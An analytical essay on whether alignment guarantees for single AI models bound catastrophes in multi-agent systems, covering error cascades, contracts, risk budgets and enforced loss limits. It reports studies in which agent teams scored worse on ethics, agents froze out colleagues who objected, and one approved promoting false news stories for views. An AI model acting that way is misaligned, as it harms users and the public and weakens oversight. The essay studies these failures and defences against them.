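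With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on the principles. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average ethics score was 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents. Single agents also refused more tasks, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference in the automated scores.

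The transcripts suggest how the difference arose. Managers divided the work, and an agent assigned only to search the web or project revenue did not consider whether the whole plan was acceptable. Some agents with broader roles did object, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped including them in emails. In a software task, an agent that had written a balanced program for recommending news approved a colleague's plan to promote false stories because they attracted more views.

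A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, greatly reduced the problem in some tasks but not in others:

| Setting | Ethics gap between single agents and teams, Opus 4.1 | The same gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Hospital treatment policy | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default". Their results support this, but they are also evidence against the second premise of the strong claim. In two of the three settings, a better model nearly closed the gap between behavior alone and in teams, so changes to a model can improve its interactions. Developers cannot rely on this, because in the news task Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in teams, but the gap stayed the same. The OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, partly because one of them already scored poorly on ethics when it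 worked alone.

*Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports results from 1,584 simulated groups in 16 languages. Giving more of the agents safety instructions improved the group's behaviour in English but worsened it in Japanese. The reversal occurred with only one of the three models, Llama, and the experiment changed the agents' instructions rather than their training, so it is weak evidence about well-trained models. Großmann acknowledges that none of the group studies he reviews establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

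### A simple model of a cascade

A small calculation shows how the reliability of each agent and the connections between agents affect a cascade differently. Suppose that *N* agents work in rounds and that each makes an average of *e* errors a round on its own. Each error, whether original or caused by another, causes an average of *r* more. One original error then leads to 1 + *r* + *r*² + … errors, counting itself. If *r* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *r*), so the expected number of errors from each round's original errors is

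*N* × *e* / (1 − *r*).

If the agents together make one original error a round (*N* × *e* = 1), the expected total is 2 errors when *r* = 0.5 and 10 when *r* = 0.9. Halving *e* halves both totals.

If *r* is above 1, the sum has no limit. Some cascades still die out early by chance, but others grow until they run out of agents to affect. Suppose that the number of errors each error causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random events. The chance *g* that one original error grows to the scale of the system then satisfies

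*g* = 1 − exp(−*rg*).

For *r* = 1.5, *g* is about 58%. If one original error occurs every ten rounds on average (*N* × *e* = 0.1), the chance that a large cascade starts in a given round is 1 − exp(−0.1 × 0.58), or about 6%. The chance that at least one starts within 50 rounds is about 95%.

If the developer makes the model ten times as reliable, the 95% falls to about 25%. This is a substantial benefit, but a large cascade will still be as big as before, because *e* doesn't affect its size. If 1,000 agents can each make the error once, and any of them can affect any other, a large cascade reaches about 580 of them at either level of reliability. Among a million agents, it would reach about 580,000.

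Lowering *r* from 1.5 to 0.9 limits the average size of a cascade to 10 errors, however many agents there are. It does not limit the worst case, and about one cascade in 60 would still contain 100 errors or more.

Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proves a related result for agents that create other agents. Some of the new agents only think and draft inside a sealed test environment, while others are authorized to take irreversible actions, such as sending out private data. The result depends on how many authorized agents each authorized agent creates on average. If that number is below 1, the risk of catastrophe falls towards zero as each agent becomes safer. If it is above 1, making agents safer cannot bring the risk below a certain floor, because authorized agents may keep multiplying until one of them causes a catastrophe.

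This is a mathematical counterpart of Perrow's strong claim, and the practical remedy is to restrict how many helpers receive authority. If each agent creates five helpers and one in ten receives authority, each agent adds an average of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 authorized agents, well below the threshold of one. The whole family then averages two authorized agents, including the first. If three in ten received authority, each agent would add an average of 1.5, which is above the threshold. The floor depends on the unrealistic assumption that the family can grow forever. Limiting the number of generations removes the floor, although, as Wang notes, this does not by itself make the risk acceptable.

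Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how errors spread among real language-model agents. They planted one false statement and counted how many agents came to rely on it. Their model has a similar threshold but includes recovery, so an error initially grows if

*βρ* > *δ*.

Here *β* is the chance that an agent relying on the statement persuades a given neighbour in the next round, *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected, and *δ* is the share of affected agents that drop the statement each round. Across four ways of connecting the agents, *β* was between 0.37 and 0.92, while *δ* was never above 0.025, and the false statement eventually reached 82% to 100% of the group. The experiments didn't measure how often errors start, but they suggest that groups without special protection can be far above the threshold.

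### Harm without any error

The cascade model's most serious omission is harm that begins without an error. If *e* is zero, the model predicts no cascades, but in Virginia the data centres' equipment disturbed the grid while working as designed.

Großmann describes a less dramatic example from research on crime-prediction software. Police record more crime wherever they are sent. The software learns from those records and sends even more police to the same places. This feedback loop can keep intensifying even if the records are accurate for every place the police visit.

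The same can happen among assistants that serve their users faithfully. Imagine a bank with 1,000 customers and enough cash to repay 300 of them at once. Each customer has an AI assistant, and a rumour makes it likely that more than 300 will withdraw their money. An assistant that acts only in its own user's interest should advise withdrawing immediately. If all 1,000 assistants give this advice, the bank fails and most customers have to wait for their money or lose it, although every assistant gave sensible advice.

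The calculation treats errors as independent, so it leaves out common-mode failure, such as many copies of one AI model failing on the same input. It also holds *r* constant, which is unlikely in a real cascade. *r* rises if each failure puts more load on the parts that still work, as happened on Microsoft's servers, and falls if people notice the problem and intervene. The calculation also counts a misspelled name and a deleted database as one error each. It is useful for showing which changes affect the size of a cascade, but not for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

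### Models that question what they receive

One reply to the strong claim is that an aligned model would lower *r* as well as *e*, because it would check doubtful information before acting on it or passing it on.

Suppose each agent sends its work to three others, and each recipient accepts a false statement half the time. Then *r* = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and large cascades are likely. If a better model accepts only 30% of false statements, *r* falls to 0.9 and the average cascade has 10 errors. With a guarantee that the model accepts at most 30% of false statements, engineers could therefore expect cascades across the whole system to average no more than 10 errors.

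*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) supports this approach. It measures how individual agents respond to errors and combines the results with the structure of the workflow to predict how strongly errors will spread. These predictions are relative, so they can help engineers choose the safer of two designs, but they don't put an upper limit on the damage.

This reply refutes the second premise as stated, because a guarantee about how a model responds to bad inputs partly describes its interactions. However, the developer controls only one of the two numbers multiplied to get *r*. If a customer connects each agent to six others instead of three, *r* rises to 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 with the same model, and the system is above the threshold again although the guarantee still holds.

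An agent's objection also has to influence the other agents. In the consulting teams, some agents objected, but the others worked around them. Xie and colleagues reduced the spread with software outside the models that tracks where each statement came from and intervenes in the messages. It prevented the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. This is strong evidence that engineers can reduce *r* without changing any model, at least when they are looking for the kind of error the researchers planted.

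### Guarantees joined to assumptions

Engineers can also attach a guarantee to explicit conditions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses assume-guarantee contracts. The assumption is what the agent's surroundings must supply, and the guarantee is what the agent must do if they supply it. For example, a contract might require a refund agent never to refund more than the original price, provided the payment system reports that price correctly. If the payment system reports the wrong price, the agent can refund too much without breaking the contract.

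Contracts for several agents can add up to a guarantee about the whole group, but *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the agents' separate obligations must together imply the shared safety goal. Suppose ten purchasing agents share a budget of $10,000. If each is guaranteed to spend no more than $1,000, the group cannot exceed the budget. But if each contract allows spending up to $10,000, the group could spend $100,000 without any agent breaking its contract.

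Wang applies similar bookkeeping to catastrophic risk. A group of agents starts with a risk budget, say a 1% chance of catastrophe. Whenever an agent asks for permission to take an irreversible action, a controller deducts an upper limit on that action's risk from the budget, or refuses if too little remains. If each approval uses 0.1%, the controller can approve ten actions. The total risk stays within 1% even if the agents' failures are related, and nobody has to know in advance how many agents there will be.

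This is a system-level bound built from local guarantees, so it contradicts the strong claim's conclusion. But it depends on demanding conditions. The test environment must be sealed, the definition of catastrophe must cover every harm that matters, and each risk estimate must remain valid given all the information available to the controller, including why an agent requested that action. Suppose half of the possible actions are harmless and half carry a 0.2% risk. If the controller deducts the average of 0.1% per action but the agents tend to request the dangerous half, the true risk can be up to twice the amount deducted.

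*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes the same point about payments. A proof that an agent's recorded spending stayed within budget does not rule out further fees added by the seller. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the world, and somebody has to check that description. Großmann raises this objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. In an open, changing environment, it is a strong assumption that the model is accurate enough.

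The weakness is easy to express as a formula:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(catastrophe if the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions fail).

If the first term is one in a million and the second is one in a thousand, the limit is about one in a thousand. A developer that made its model a thousand times safer would hardly change that limit. It would do more good by helping its customers make sure the assumptions hold.

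An organization can rely on a guarantee in a setting where it no longer applies, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the 737 MAX in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Its good record in the tanker was much weaker evidence about how it would perform in the new aircraft. A company that takes a model tested as a chatbot and gives it access to a bank account makes a similar assumption.

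Somebody therefore has to check the assumptions after release. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, recommend systems for reporting accidents and near misses. They write that normal accident theory implies severe AI incidents are inevitable over time. If this means that safety work cannot make such incidents very rare, it goes beyond the evidence, but their recommendation does not depend on it. They regard an American aviation system as the best template for voluntary reporting. The aviation regulator has NASA run it because people are more willing to report problems to an organization that cannot punish them. Such reports could reveal that customers are using a model outside the guarantee's assumptions before a serious accident occurs.

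### What an aligned agent can foresee

A defender of alignment could object that an agent that really shared people's goals would care about harm to the whole system, not just about its own task, so it would not promote false news or help start a bank run.

Good intentions help only if the agent can foresee the harm. Kroll and colleagues describe a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much had been spent on treating them. Less had been spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not foresee that their choice of measure would cause it. An AI agent may know far more than those developers, but it may also see only a small part of a job, as the agents in the consulting teams did.

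An agent can also foresee harm without being able to prevent it. In the bank example, if one assistant advises its user to wait while the other 999 advise withdrawing, the bank still fails and that user loses money. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that cooperative assistants could help people find common ground that they could not reach before. If the assistants could agree to advise waiting, and verify that the others would do so, they might protect all their users. But they would need a way to make and check commitments, which is part of the system and not a property of any one model.

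Großmann prefers to judge alignment as courts judge negligence, by what was knowable at the time, so a perfectly aligned agent can take part in a catastrophe that nobody foresaw. Someone could instead define a perfectly aligned agent as one that never contributes to a result people would regret. The strong claim would then be false by definition if every part of a system were such an agent, but the definition would be useless as a guarantee. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its users would have been delighted. If transformers later caused a disaster, this definition would make the system misaligned, although nobody could have tested for that in 2000.

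### Leveson's lifeboats

These replies all propose ways for engineers to learn more about the system from a model's behaviour. Dulac and colleagues, including Nancy Leveson, instead begin with the losses they want to prevent. Their lifeboat example showed that engineers can limit a loss without predicting its cause. Engineers can also remove a hazard. For example, a connector that fits only the right socket prevents a wiring mistake whether the technician is tired, careless or misinformed.

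AI systems can have similar protections. An agent without a password for the live database cannot delete it, whether it misunderstood its instructions, ignored them or copied another agent's mistake. If 1,000 agents each control an account that can pay out at most $10,000, the accounts cannot lose more than $10 million in total. Nobody needs to understand the models to calculate that limit, and it holds even when the losses come from an interaction in which no agent makes an error.

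Limiting losses in this way is the best answer to Perrow, because it does not depend on foreseeing the interactions he thought nobody could foresee. But each limit covers only one kind of loss. The payment cap does not stop an agent from publishing private data, and it works only if software outside the agents enforces it. Knight Capital had an account limit, but nothing enforced it. A barrier can also interact with the rest of the system, as trading halts did in 2015 when they made some funds harder to price.

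Some hazards also cannot be removed because they are part of what people want the system to do. An agent that repairs a power grid must be able to switch off lines. Its designers can limit it to one line at a time and make it wait for the voltage to settle, but repairs will take longer. Dulac and colleagues accept that safety involves such trade-offs, though they think simpler and more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. They add that how much risk to accept for greater speed or output is a moral and political question that engineers can inform but not settle.

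The comparison with lifeboats is weakest for the largest disasters. Passengers in a lifeboat need a rescue ship or a shore, and a company recovering from a cloud outage needs working suppliers, electricity and communications. A catastrophe that disabled many of these at once would leave less help for everyone. Measures that limit losses therefore have to work early, while most of the surrounding system is intact. Kroll and colleagues argue that designing a system without the hazard is better still, and that AI research neglects this kind of design. Like Hopkins, they think people usually knew about the hazards before a disaster, which makes them less pessimistic than Perrow about prevention but no more confident in guarantees about models.

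### The version of the claim that survives

The strong claim is false as stated, because a guarantee can limit the probability of any catastrophe that requires the model to take a particular step. Suppose a disaster can happen only if one model approves a forbidden request, and the model is guaranteed to do so with a probability of at most one in a billion per attempt. With a million attempts a year, the chance of the disaster is at most 0.1% a year.

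Even this limit depends on two facts about the system: the number of attempts, and that the disaster can't happen any other way. With a billion attempts a year, the same guarantee would allow an average of one wrong approval every year. If a second model could also approve the request, the guarantee about the first would no longer limit the risk of the disaster.

A model-level guarantee cannot by itself bound the probability or size of a system-level catastrophe, but it can when combined with enforced limits on the model's surroundings, such as how many copies run, what they can access, how many others each can influence and how much damage they can do before something stops them. The resulting bound applies only to the kinds of harm those limits cover, and it fails if the limits fail.

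The developer's alignment work is still valuable under this narrower claim, since it makes harmful actions rarer and can slow the spread of errors. But a guarantee about the model does not bound the harm the system can cause until somebody has established what the model is connected to. A payment cap, by contrast, can limit a financial loss even if nobody knows how the model will behave.
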